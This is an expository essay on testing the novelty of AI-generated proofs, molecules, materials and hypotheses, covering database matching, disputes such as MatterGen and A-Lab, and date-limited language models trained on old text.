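A Lean proof records every earlier definition and theorem it uses, so a program can compare these with the ones used in older proofs. Somani, who also obtained the proof of problem 281, used this in *PriorProof* (2026) to score how unusual a proof's route was, given what Lean's main library, Mathlib, contained at the start of the quarter in which the proof appeared.

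The program first lists the earlier results that the proof depends on, removes routine ones and groups the rest into families $f_i$, each with a weight $w_i$. It then finds the 32 older theorems whose statements most resemble that of the new theorem $D$. From the proofs of those theorems, and to a lesser extent from the rest of the library, it estimates the probability $q_t(f_i\mid D)$ that a proof of $D$ would use each family. The score is

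$$S_t(D)=\sum_i w_i\left[-\log q_t(f_i\mid D)\right]$$

Each term is a surprisal, which is larger the less probable the family was. Suppose that proofs of similar theorems use results on compact sets with probability 0.2, results on continuous functions with probability 0.1 and measure theory with probability 0.001, and that all the weights are 1. A proof that uses compact sets and continuous functions scores 1.6 + 2.3 = 3.9, while one that uses compact sets and measure theory scores 1.6 + 6.9 = 8.5.

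To test the score, Somani showed mathematicians 76 pairs of topology proofs and asked which proof in each pair took the less standard route. Somani counted three mathematicians' answers and excluded those of a fourth, who had spent a median of seven seconds per pair. PriorProof matched the majority on 53 pairs (70%), and GPT-5 mini, the best language model tested, matched it on 60 (79%). With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

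Twelve of the pairs were contrasts that Somani picked by hand, and PriorProof got 11 of them right. It got 42 of the other 64 right, or 66%. The mathematicians were unanimous on only 49 of the 76 pairs, so no method could have agreed with every mathematician on every pair. PriorProof did best where the two scores were far apart, matching the majority on 16 of the 19 pairs with the largest gaps.

The test's design may explain part of the language model's lead. GPT-5 mini had also written the plain-language summaries of the proofs that the mathematicians and the models read, so what it emphasized could have influenced everyone's answers. When Somani reran the same test, GPT-5 mini gave a different answer on 17 of 100 presentations. PriorProof's advantages are that anyone can see which family of results raised a score and that its estimates come from a library with a fixed date. But the small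 model that matches theorem statements was first trained on general data that may include mathematics from after that date.

A clumsy proof can also score high, because rare results add to the total even when they are irrelevant. Somani built a check for needless detours within a proof, but it was inactive in the experiment because the extracted data didn't include the proofs' internal steps. The score also doesn't capture new definitions or new connections between familiar families of results. The proof of problem 1196 would probably score as unusual, since the formula came from outside the usual methods. The unit distance disproof might score as ordinary if the MAA's account is right.

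These weaknesses matter more for the Riemann proof. PriorProof covered 248 theorems from one area of a library that people had edited carefully. A machine-written proof of 17 million lines could score very high because of one brilliant idea or because of thousands of unnecessary detours, and the total wouldn't show which. Mathematicians could still use the breakdown by family to decide which parts to read first.

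## Matching molecules, materials and genes against databases

A molecule, crystal or protein is easier to compare with earlier work than a proof of 17 million lines, because it has a definite structure or sequence that can't be reworded. Scientists have spent decades cataloguing the known ones, and a program can search those catalogues for a match. This check is more precise than any comparison of ideas, but it still goes wrong, mostly because somebody has to decide when two structures count as the same.

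### Molecules

An exact match is the easy case. Standard software turns any drawing of a molecule into an identifier, and two drawings of the same molecule get the same one. To find near matches, chemists use molecular fingerprints. A fingerprint is a list of yes-or-no entries, each recording whether the molecule contains a particular fragment. If one molecule has $a$ fragments, another has $b$ and they share $c$, their Tanimoto similarity is

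$$T=\frac{c}{a+b-c}$$

This is the number of shared fragments divided by the number that appear in either molecule, so identical fingerprints score 1.

In a toy fingerprint with six fragments, the painkiller paracetamol has four: a benzene ring, an amide group on the ring, a methyl group and a hydroxyl group on the ring. Phenacetin, an older painkiller that the body converts into paracetamol, has the first three plus an ether link on the ring and a CH₂ group. They share three fragments, so $T$ = 3 / (4 + 5 − 3) = 0.5. Real fingerprints usually have a thousand or more entries, which a program derives from each atom's surroundings. Different kinds of fingerprint give different scores for the same pair, so any threshold for "new" is a convention. Most fingerprints also ignore the difference between a molecule and its mirror image, although the two can act differently in the body.

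A well-known dispute shows what the score can miss. In 2019 Alex Zhavoronkov and colleagues at the drug company Insilico Medicine reported in *Nature Biotechnology* that their generative model had designed inhibitors of DDR1, an enzyme linked to scarring, in 21 days. They made six of the molecules and tested the best in mice. Pat Walters and Mark Murcko replied in the same journal that this molecule was strikingly similar to ponatinib, a leukaemia drug that also inhibits DDR1. The model's training data had included known DDR1 inhibitors. The main change was replacing ponatinib's amide group with a small ring, a swap medicinal chemists know well.

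An exact search would have found no match for the molecule. A fingerprint comparison would have found some resemblance but probably understated it, because changing one group in the middle of a molecule alters every fragment that overlaps it. Resemblance doesn't prove copying, since two drugs that fit the same pocket in an enzyme tend to have similar structures.

### Proteins and genomes

For proteins, the usual measure is sequence identity. A program lines up two chains of amino acids, leaving gaps where one has extra units, and calculates the share of aligned positions that match. MKTAYIAK and MKSAYLAK, for example, match at six of eight positions, an identity of 75%. Low identity doesn't guarantee a new kind of protein, because proteins with less than 30% identity can fold into the same shape and do the same job.

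A whole-genome identity score can make a design look newer than it is. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* describes phages (viruses that infect bacteria) whose genomes came from Evo, a model trained on DNA. Some differed enough from every known phage to count as separate species, which virologists generally define as less than about 95% identity. By that standard, only about 270 changes to the roughly 5,400-letter genome of the phage ΦX174 would be enough to make a "new species".

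### Crystals and disorder

A crystal is a small box of atoms, called the unit cell, repeated in every direction. The same crystal can be described with many different boxes, so a structure-matching program reduces the two structures it is comparing to their smallest boxes, scales them to the same volume, and looks for a rotation or shift that lines up their atoms within a tolerance.

The main difficulty is disorder, in which two elements share the same positions at random. The usual quantum-mechanical calculations need a definite atom at every position, so databases of computed crystals contain ordered stand-ins for disordered materials. A model trained on them proposes ordered crystals too. Suppose a known material has metal sites that are half tantalum and half chromium at random, and a model proposes a version in which the two metals alternate. A simple matching program classifies the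 proposal as new because the two structures have different repeating units with different atoms in them. In the laboratory, trying to make either one would give the same substance.

This problem arises in three disputes about AI-designed materials. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a system that had predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed a selection of them in 2024 and found little evidence of any that were novel, credible and useful at once. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements. DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. This is good evidence that the stability predictions were sound but poor evidence that the materials were new, since those scientists had found them without GNoME.

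A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Its developers reported that it had made 41 of its 58 target compounds in 17 days and that all 41 were new. Josh Leeman and colleagues examined every product and concluded that none was new. They found that two thirds were probably known disordered materials that the targets had represented as ordered, and that the automatic analysis of the X-ray data was often unreliable. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that a human could analyse the data better but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. *Nature* has since corrected the paper, as *Chemical & Engineering News* reported in early 2026.

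The third dispute concerns MatterGen, a diffusion model from Microsoft. Its developers, Claudio Zeni and colleagues, checked its proposals against a reference pool that included the ICSD, a database of most crystal structures found by experiment. They then made one of the proposed materials, TaCr₂O₆, and reported that the product was a disordered version with one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, identified the product as a material first reported in 1971, whose metal sites are half tantalum and half chromium.

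The 1972 structure of that material was in MatterGen's reference pool. The two structures look different at first because the oxygen atoms around each metal stretch in different directions, but rotating one structure by 90° makes them match within measurement error. The training data also contained three ordered versions of the 1971 material.

The compositions still differ, with one third tantalum in the predicted material and one half in the old one, so Juelsholt also reanalysed the team's X-ray data. The published analysis had treated the atoms as still, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. With realistic vibrations, the tantalum share was 43%, closer to the old material than to the predicted one. Juelsholt cautions that this figure may also be off because details of the instrument were missing.

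Tantalum and chromium oxides form a continuous series, so anyone can name a composition that nobody has made, such as 49% tantalum. No catalogue lists every possible composition. Juelsholt would count such a composition as a significant find if nobody had considered that part of the series before, or if the exact proportions gave much better properties. The predicted recipe, TaCr₂O₆, met neither condition. Its developers had aimed for a material that resists compression, but the product's bulk modulus, which measures this resistance, was 169 gigapascals, lower than the 1971 material's 181.

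Juelsholt did not contact the MatterGen team before publishing. In its own paper, the team had already warned about disorder, and it had built a matching program that allows for it. Juelsholt found no other published MatterGen proposal that was already known, apart from some iron-based oxides, which the team itself suspected were disordered versions of known materials. The catalogues also contain errors. The Materials Project, a source of MatterGen's training data, lists one tantalum-chromium oxide as experimentally confirmed with a structure that it doesn't have.

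Counting "new and stable" crystals also rewards the least adventurous methods. Szymanski and Bartel (2025), in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, compared four generative methods with ion exchange, which swaps elements in known compounds for similar ones. Ion exchange was better at producing crystals that were both new and stable, but many of them closely resembled known compounds. The generative models were better at proposing new structural frameworks. (Szymanski was also the first author of the A-Lab paper.)

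### Known but unpublished

Unlike a forgotten proof that was once published, a laboratory's unpublished discovery does not appear in any database, so a search cannot reveal that a model's output merely repeats it.

In early 2025 the microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out, but not published, how cf-PICIs come to be in many species of bacteria. These stretches of bacterial DNA travel between cells by exploiting phages. They build the head of a virus to carry their DNA, but not the tail needed to enter a cell. The team had found that they pick up tails from different phages, including tails floating outside cells. The team then asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system that generates research hypotheses, how cf-PICIs spread so widely. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues,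 2025) reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's result.

According to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*, Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his research, and the company said it did not. David Gerard, a critic quoted in ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), objected that the system had been given an earlier paper by the team that contained the answer.

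That paper, from 2023, showed that the elements steal phage tails. But the team then believed that the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, so the paper lacked the step that explains the spread between species. Penadés said that everything had been published "but in different bits" and that the system put it together. The hypothesis therefore looks like a new claim recombined from published parts. The researchers who knew those parts best had not made the connection in 2023, which suggests that it wasn't obvious. But the system received a well-posed question and the most relevant paper, which is a good part of the work. Comparing two days with ten years is misleading, because the ten years included the experiments that proved the answer.

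The second case is more contentious. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that the company's AI agents had made a discovery in the DNA of phages. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a search through 1.9 billion protein clusters for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents picked out a family of these enzymes whose genes sit beside a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. CRISPR, the basis of a gene-editing technology, was also first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats.

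A sequence search alone couldn't settle whether Anthropic's finding was new. The DNA was already in public databases, and Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. It claimed to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports the objection of biologist Lucas Harrington and others that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out its function.

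*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) collects both sides' statements. Mestre's team had come across the enzymes in 2022 and had known of the repeats for more than a year. It had also shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that this information had been used to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that Claude had not been trained on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

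Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and told CNN that people had more likely guided the search further than Anthropic suggested. According to Anthropic's announcement, its scientists contributed only the first prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report describes a search without human intervention, then a second phase in which the researchers directed the analysis. Knowledge of the systems may also have spread by word of mouth. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told *The New York Times* that "many of us know about these systems".

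### Telling rediscovery from leakage

Access is weak evidence of copying here, even though courts accept it as part of the proof, because Claude's users type in a great deal that never reaches a training corpus. The match is also weak evidence, because the repeats exist in the DNA and an independent search would lead to the same description as a stolen draft.

A shared arbitrary detail would be stronger evidence of copying. If the Copenhagen drafts mistakenly gave the length of the repeat as 230 letters, for example, Claude's report might contain the same mistake. An independent analysis might make that error one time in a hundred, while a copy would probably keep it. Rural's fictitious telephone listings exposed Feist's copying in the same way. A private nickname, such as the Copenhagen team's "jumbotrons" for the enzymes, would also be evidence if it appeared in Claude's report.

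If the team first mentioned the repeats to Claude after the training cutoff of the model that ran the search, the model can't have learned about them from those conversations. If the team mentioned them earlier, an outside auditor could search the training data, including post-training data, for the team's text and nicknames. Anthropic's denial is the only public evidence on this point so far.

Yoon and colleagues report that in the agents' transcripts Claude reads the DNA and recognises the repeats, and that internal signals in the model, Mythos 5, respond to repeated DNA. These findings make it plausible that the model spotted the pattern without help. An auditor would still need the original prompt, the full list of candidates and the reasons for the choice to learn why the agents looked at that stretch of DNA and why people chose it for further work.

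Researchers could also plant artificial repeats beside other enzymes in a copy of the database and rerun the search. If the agents flagged the planted repeats about as often as the real ones, they would not have needed a hint. Researchers could also try a model whose training ended before 2022, but older models are weaker, so only a success would be informative.

For the phage hypothesis, the equivalent test is to rerun the co-scientist many times with the 2023 paper removed from both the prompt and its searches. If the hypothesis disappeared, the paper had supplied an essential part of it. If it kept appearing, the system could have assembled the answer from other sources, or the wording of the question might have revealed it. Giving the same question and papers to microbiologists outside the team would help distinguish these possibilities.

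## Withholding knowledge from training

If evaluators reran Google's co-scientist without the Imperial team's 2023 paper, co-scientist's underlying model might still have been trained on the paper. To rule out copying from the training data, researchers can train a model on data that lacks an idea and see whether it produces the idea anyway. If it does, it must have assembled the idea from other material or taken it from the question. Researchers can measure how much the idea's presence helps by comparing this model with one trained on the same data plus the idea. Near access-freeness uses the same kind of comparison for copyrighted works.

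The easiest way to withhold an idea is to leave out everything written after a certain date, because then nobody has to find every document that restates the idea.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence, meaning it has the full range of human cognitive abilities.

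General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, and much of what Einstein needed was in print by 1911. He had published special relativity in 1905 and argued in 1907 that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly in a way Newton's law doesn't explain. The test is therefore whether a model can find the step that connects these parts. It would be much harder with a cutoff of 1906, which would exclude Einstein's 1907 argument.

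Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can't take this step. He follows Einstein's picture of discovery as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by deduction. He grants that a model could plausibly do the deduction if given Einstein's assumptions. But he thinks it is structurally incapable of finding those assumptions, because there were too few observations to generalise from and axioms can't be deduced.

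The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute this, since most of them use accepted axioms to settle questions people had already posed, but they may make it harder to distinguish jumping from deducing. For example, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture a real conceptual advance because the model introduced small new abstractions, even though it drew on ideas already in the literature. His view appears in 张 (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article about attempts to build models from historical text.

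### Could anyone extrapolate mathematics from its past?

In *All the math we will not see*, the mathematician Della Corte (2026) imagines Babylon in 600 BC with today's chips and training methods but only Egyptian and Babylonian mathematics to train on. He doubts anyone would expect the resulting system to reach Archimedes' results on the stability of paraboloids. He also thinks few would expect a system trained on the mathematics of 1550 to invent forcing, a twentieth-century technique for showing that the standard axioms can't settle certain questions.

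Della Corte's explanation is that mathematics "is not an extrapolation from prior state". It also grows out of practical needs, physical experience, taste and negotiation among mathematicians, as when they settled on standard axioms. A language model trains on far more recorded mathematics than any person could read, but it gets almost nothing from the physical world.

These thought experiments are a little unfair to the model because they compare one system with a fixed corpus to centuries of people building on each other's work. No single mathematician of 1550 would have invented forcing either. A fairer version would let many copies of the model publish, criticise and learn from their own results for a long time.

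Della Corte's argument is a better objection to rediscovery as a test. He allows that AI might one day propose new paradigms, but expects them to differ from the ones people would have found. A rediscovery test gives no credit for those, and neither does checking ideas against later publications. The problem is smaller for the 1911 test because the gap is only four years. Several physicists were trying to reconcile gravity with special relativity in that period, so the next step was less arbitrary than forcing would have been in 1550.

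### Models trained on old text

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters. The model card for *GPT-1905* (2026) describes a version trained on about 40 billion tokens of text with a cutoff just before special relativity. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces Polish models limited to text from before 1918 and also lists Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

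Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, is the closest thing so far to Hassabis's test. According to 张, Hla described to the model phenomena that physicists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But it usually failed, writing plausible old-fashioned physics that didn't relate the phenomena to one another.

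The answer about pulses is weaker evidence than it seems. Newton thought that light consisted of particles, and nineteenth-century books discuss his theory at length, so the model may have applied an old idea to a new effect. In 1905, Einstein proposed that the energy of each particle is proportional to the light's frequency, which gave physicists a relationship to measure.

Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could write Python programs. They showed the models a few example programs and gave them 100 attempts at each of a set of simple problems. The models solved very few, though larger models did slightly better. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote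 the decoding function by copying the encoder and changing one plus sign to a minus sign.

Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. That may be true, but with 100 attempts the model could easily have succeeded by luck. A model that made this one change at random in 1% of its attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. The success rate per attempt, along with the rate of equally small changes that make no sense, would show which explanation is more likely.

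### How later knowledge gets in

The training corpus for Levine and colleagues' model was supposed to end in 1930, but an earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

Some leaks come from documents with the wrong date, and others from old books with modern introductions or footnotes. Luo and colleagues traced two of their model's leaks to library catalogues, where the main date for a volume of a journal or other series can be the year the series began. A volume from the 1960s can therefore be mistaken for a document from before 1913, which is how information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into the model's training data. Levine and colleagues found that AI systems for transcribing old pages can also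 cause leaks, because they sometimes insert modern facts.

One way to look for leaks is to measure how unlikely the model rates a description of an event, in bits per byte of text. If a description takes up 100 bytes and the model gives it a probability of 2^−120, it scores 1.2. The scores of date-limited models rise for events around their cutoffs, while those of a modern model stay flat. But a few leaked documents would hardly change the average, so this test could miss them.

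Luo and colleagues therefore also asked models directly about 1,744 historical events between 1700 and 2025. The table shows how often a model gave correct information that was not in the question.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (Levine and colleagues) | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
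| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The last column understates the leakage, because these models often fail to recall things that are certainly in their corpora. TypewriterLM recalled about a fifth of the earlier events. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, about 3% of the later events (0.6 / 20.3) are somewhere in its corpus. This estimate is rough because some correct answers may be guesses, and an event mentioned in a single leaked document is harder to recall than a well-covered one. TimeCapsuleLLM's clean record is very weak evidence that its corpus has no leaks, because it recalls almost nothing about its own period.

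Filtering can also make a corpus look cleaner than it is. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, points out that if researchers delete documents containing certain modern markers, finding no such markers afterward shows only that the deletion worked.

Withheld knowledge can also get in during post-training. Levine and colleagues turned their model into a chatbot using two of Anthropic's models, one to judge its answers and the other to hold sample conversations with it. The 7-billion-parameter version ended up answering in listicles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, building every sample answer from a passage written before 1913 and using only words from that passage and a short list of function words such as "the". Their chatbots did slightly worse than GPT-1900, which learned from answers that a modern model had written without those restrictions.

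Post-training is especially risky for a discovery test. According to the card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla's standard model includes some data from after 1900, and a cleaner version goes through "discovery RL", a stage of reinforcement learning. If the judge in such a stage scores answers using modern physics, its rewards can push a model towards the right theory even when the corpus contains no modern documents.

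### Too little text

The failures of these models are weak evidence of what a more capable model could do with the same knowledge. The models struggle with basic science, so nobody should expect them to produce general relativity. On a set of easy grade-school science questions, TypewriterLM answered 43.3% correctly and Levine and colleagues' model answered 55.8%, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion parameters.

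The small size of the corpora is part of the problem. OLMo 2 trained on about 18 times as many tokens as Levine and colleagues' model and 85 times as many as TypewriterLM. Scanning errors are another part. In one of Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on old texts transcribed by standard software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

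The tests themselves account for some of the gap. Levine and colleagues trained a modern model on web text, with the same design and computing budget as their original model. Removing questions that made no sense for 1930 roughly halved the modern model's lead. Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in the prose of around 1800, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, fell from 48.2% to 41.2%.

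Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would be a big improvement but still far less capable than the models that proved theorems in 2026. The supply of text from before 1931 is fixed, so any further gains in a date-limited model would have to come from better training methods.

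### Questions that give the answer away

A date-limited model can still get help from the person asking. Hla gave GPT-1900 the lift thought experiment, an idea Einstein had in 1907. Even mentioning the photoelectric effect is a hint, because physicists in 1900 knew of many puzzling observations, most of which did not overturn anything, and picking out the important ones was part of the discovery. The European patent rule against including pointers to the solution in the problem addresses the same difficulty.

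A tester could mix the important observation with others that turned out to have ordinary explanations, and ask the model the same question about each. If the model also proposed that sound or heat comes in separate pulses, its answer about light would look like a stock response.

Because date-limited models are weak, some researchers test a modern model and disguise the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's terminology. The discoveries are still in the training corpus, so the test works only if the model doesn't recognise them.

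*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports how much a model's accuracy can depend on recognising the material. A 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence, such as Einstein's account of moving bodies against Lorentz's, which relied on an aether. Three of the five episodes were historical, and the researchers constructed the other two. The model was right in 87% of trials when the episodes kept their real names, but in only 48%, about the same as guessing, when the researchers renamed everything. Even with the names changed, it picked Einstein's account every time, because the formula $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

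Recall may not explain the whole drop. Accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on the two constructed episodes, which have no history for a model to recall. Renaming may have made the problems harder to understand.

### Mosaics of training patches

For small image generators, researchers can calculate what a model will produce from its training data, without any guesswork about what it remembers. The theory by Kamb and Ganguli makes this possible for convolutional networks, which build new pictures out of training patches. In the theory, the direction in which such a network moves pixel $p$ of a noisy image $x$ is

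$$s_t(x)_p=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_{\varphi}\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\varphi_0-x_p\right)W_t(\varphi\mid x_{\Omega_p})$$

The sum runs over every patch $\varphi$ from every position in every training image, and $\varphi_0$ is the pixel at the patch's centre. $W_t$ is the probability that $x_{\Omega_p}$, the neighbourhood of pixel $p$, came from that patch. The formula for a perfect learner used whole training images instead of patches.

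Suppose there are two training images, each a ring of 20 pixels, one all black and the other all white. A neighbourhood is a pixel and the two beside it. By the end of the process, each pixel takes the colour at the centre of the training patch closest to its neighbourhood, which here is the majority colour of the three pixels. The process can therefore settle on any ring whose black and white stretches are all at least two pixels long. There are 15,126 such rings, including the two training images, so 15,124 are new.

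Each pixel's colour comes from a training image, but all the new rings contain edges between black and white, which neither training image has. Similarly, new n-grams appear where borrowed snippets of text meet.

The theory's close fit to real convolutional networks depends on one adjustable quantity, the size of the neighbourhood at each stage of denoising. Its formula also gives the weight of every training patch behind every pixel, so it can show exactly how the training data contributed to an output, which influence estimates can only approximate.

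The patch formula fit less closely when models used attention, which Kamb and Ganguli think helps to combine patches into a coherent picture of a particular thing. A rule based only on small neighbourhoods can't, for example, ensure that a coat has two sleeves. Language models depend on attention throughout, and any earlier word can affect the next one. The patch formula therefore doesn't apply to them, and the theory doesn't predict how large the borrowed pieces of a sentence or an argument would be.

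### Holding out a fact or a law

For language models, the closest equivalent is to remove one fact and retrain. In the slug example, researchers would delete every document that connects coffee grounds with snails, keep those about coffee grounds and slugs, and count how often the retrained model produces the snail remedy. They would compare this rate with that of an otherwise identical model trained on all the documents, and with the rate for false remedies such as orange peel.

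Two of the retraining studies described earlier come close to this. Sindlinger and colleagues were testing influence estimates, so they kept only the facts that a model got wrong when trained without the supporting sentences. The facts it still got right would be more useful for measuring recombination. Nadkarni and colleagues' models answered many questions without the best-matching documents, but they may have learned some of the answers earlier in training, so it isn't clear how many they inferred.

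Artificial data avoid the problem of stray documents. Mullainathan and colleagues, whose work 张 also describes, trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would arrive at the law of gravitation. It learned something about the orbits, but the laws it implied were all wrong and differed from one planetary system to the next, which a researcher who looked only at its predictions might not have noticed.

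*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes doing this more widely, with artificial worlds whose hidden laws a system has to discover. The laws can differ from real physics, for example by making gravity weaken faster with distance, so that even a model trained on the whole web couldn't have learned them. The paper argues that if the same systems succeeded in artificial worlds but failed in the real one, the remaining laws of physics might be too complex or too hard to test.

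A success in a small model is likely to carry over to larger ones if the idea was really missing from the corpus. A failure is much less likely to carry over, because the Python scores rose slowly with model size, and a small model may fail because it doesn't know the parts, not because it can't combine them. Researchers can check for this by testing the parts separately and counting only the cases in which the model knows both.

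Larger models are also harder to test because they recall more. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, the largest model recalled the most events from after its cutoff. A few stray documents that have no effect on a model with a billion parameters could be enough for a model with a trillion to learn the answer.
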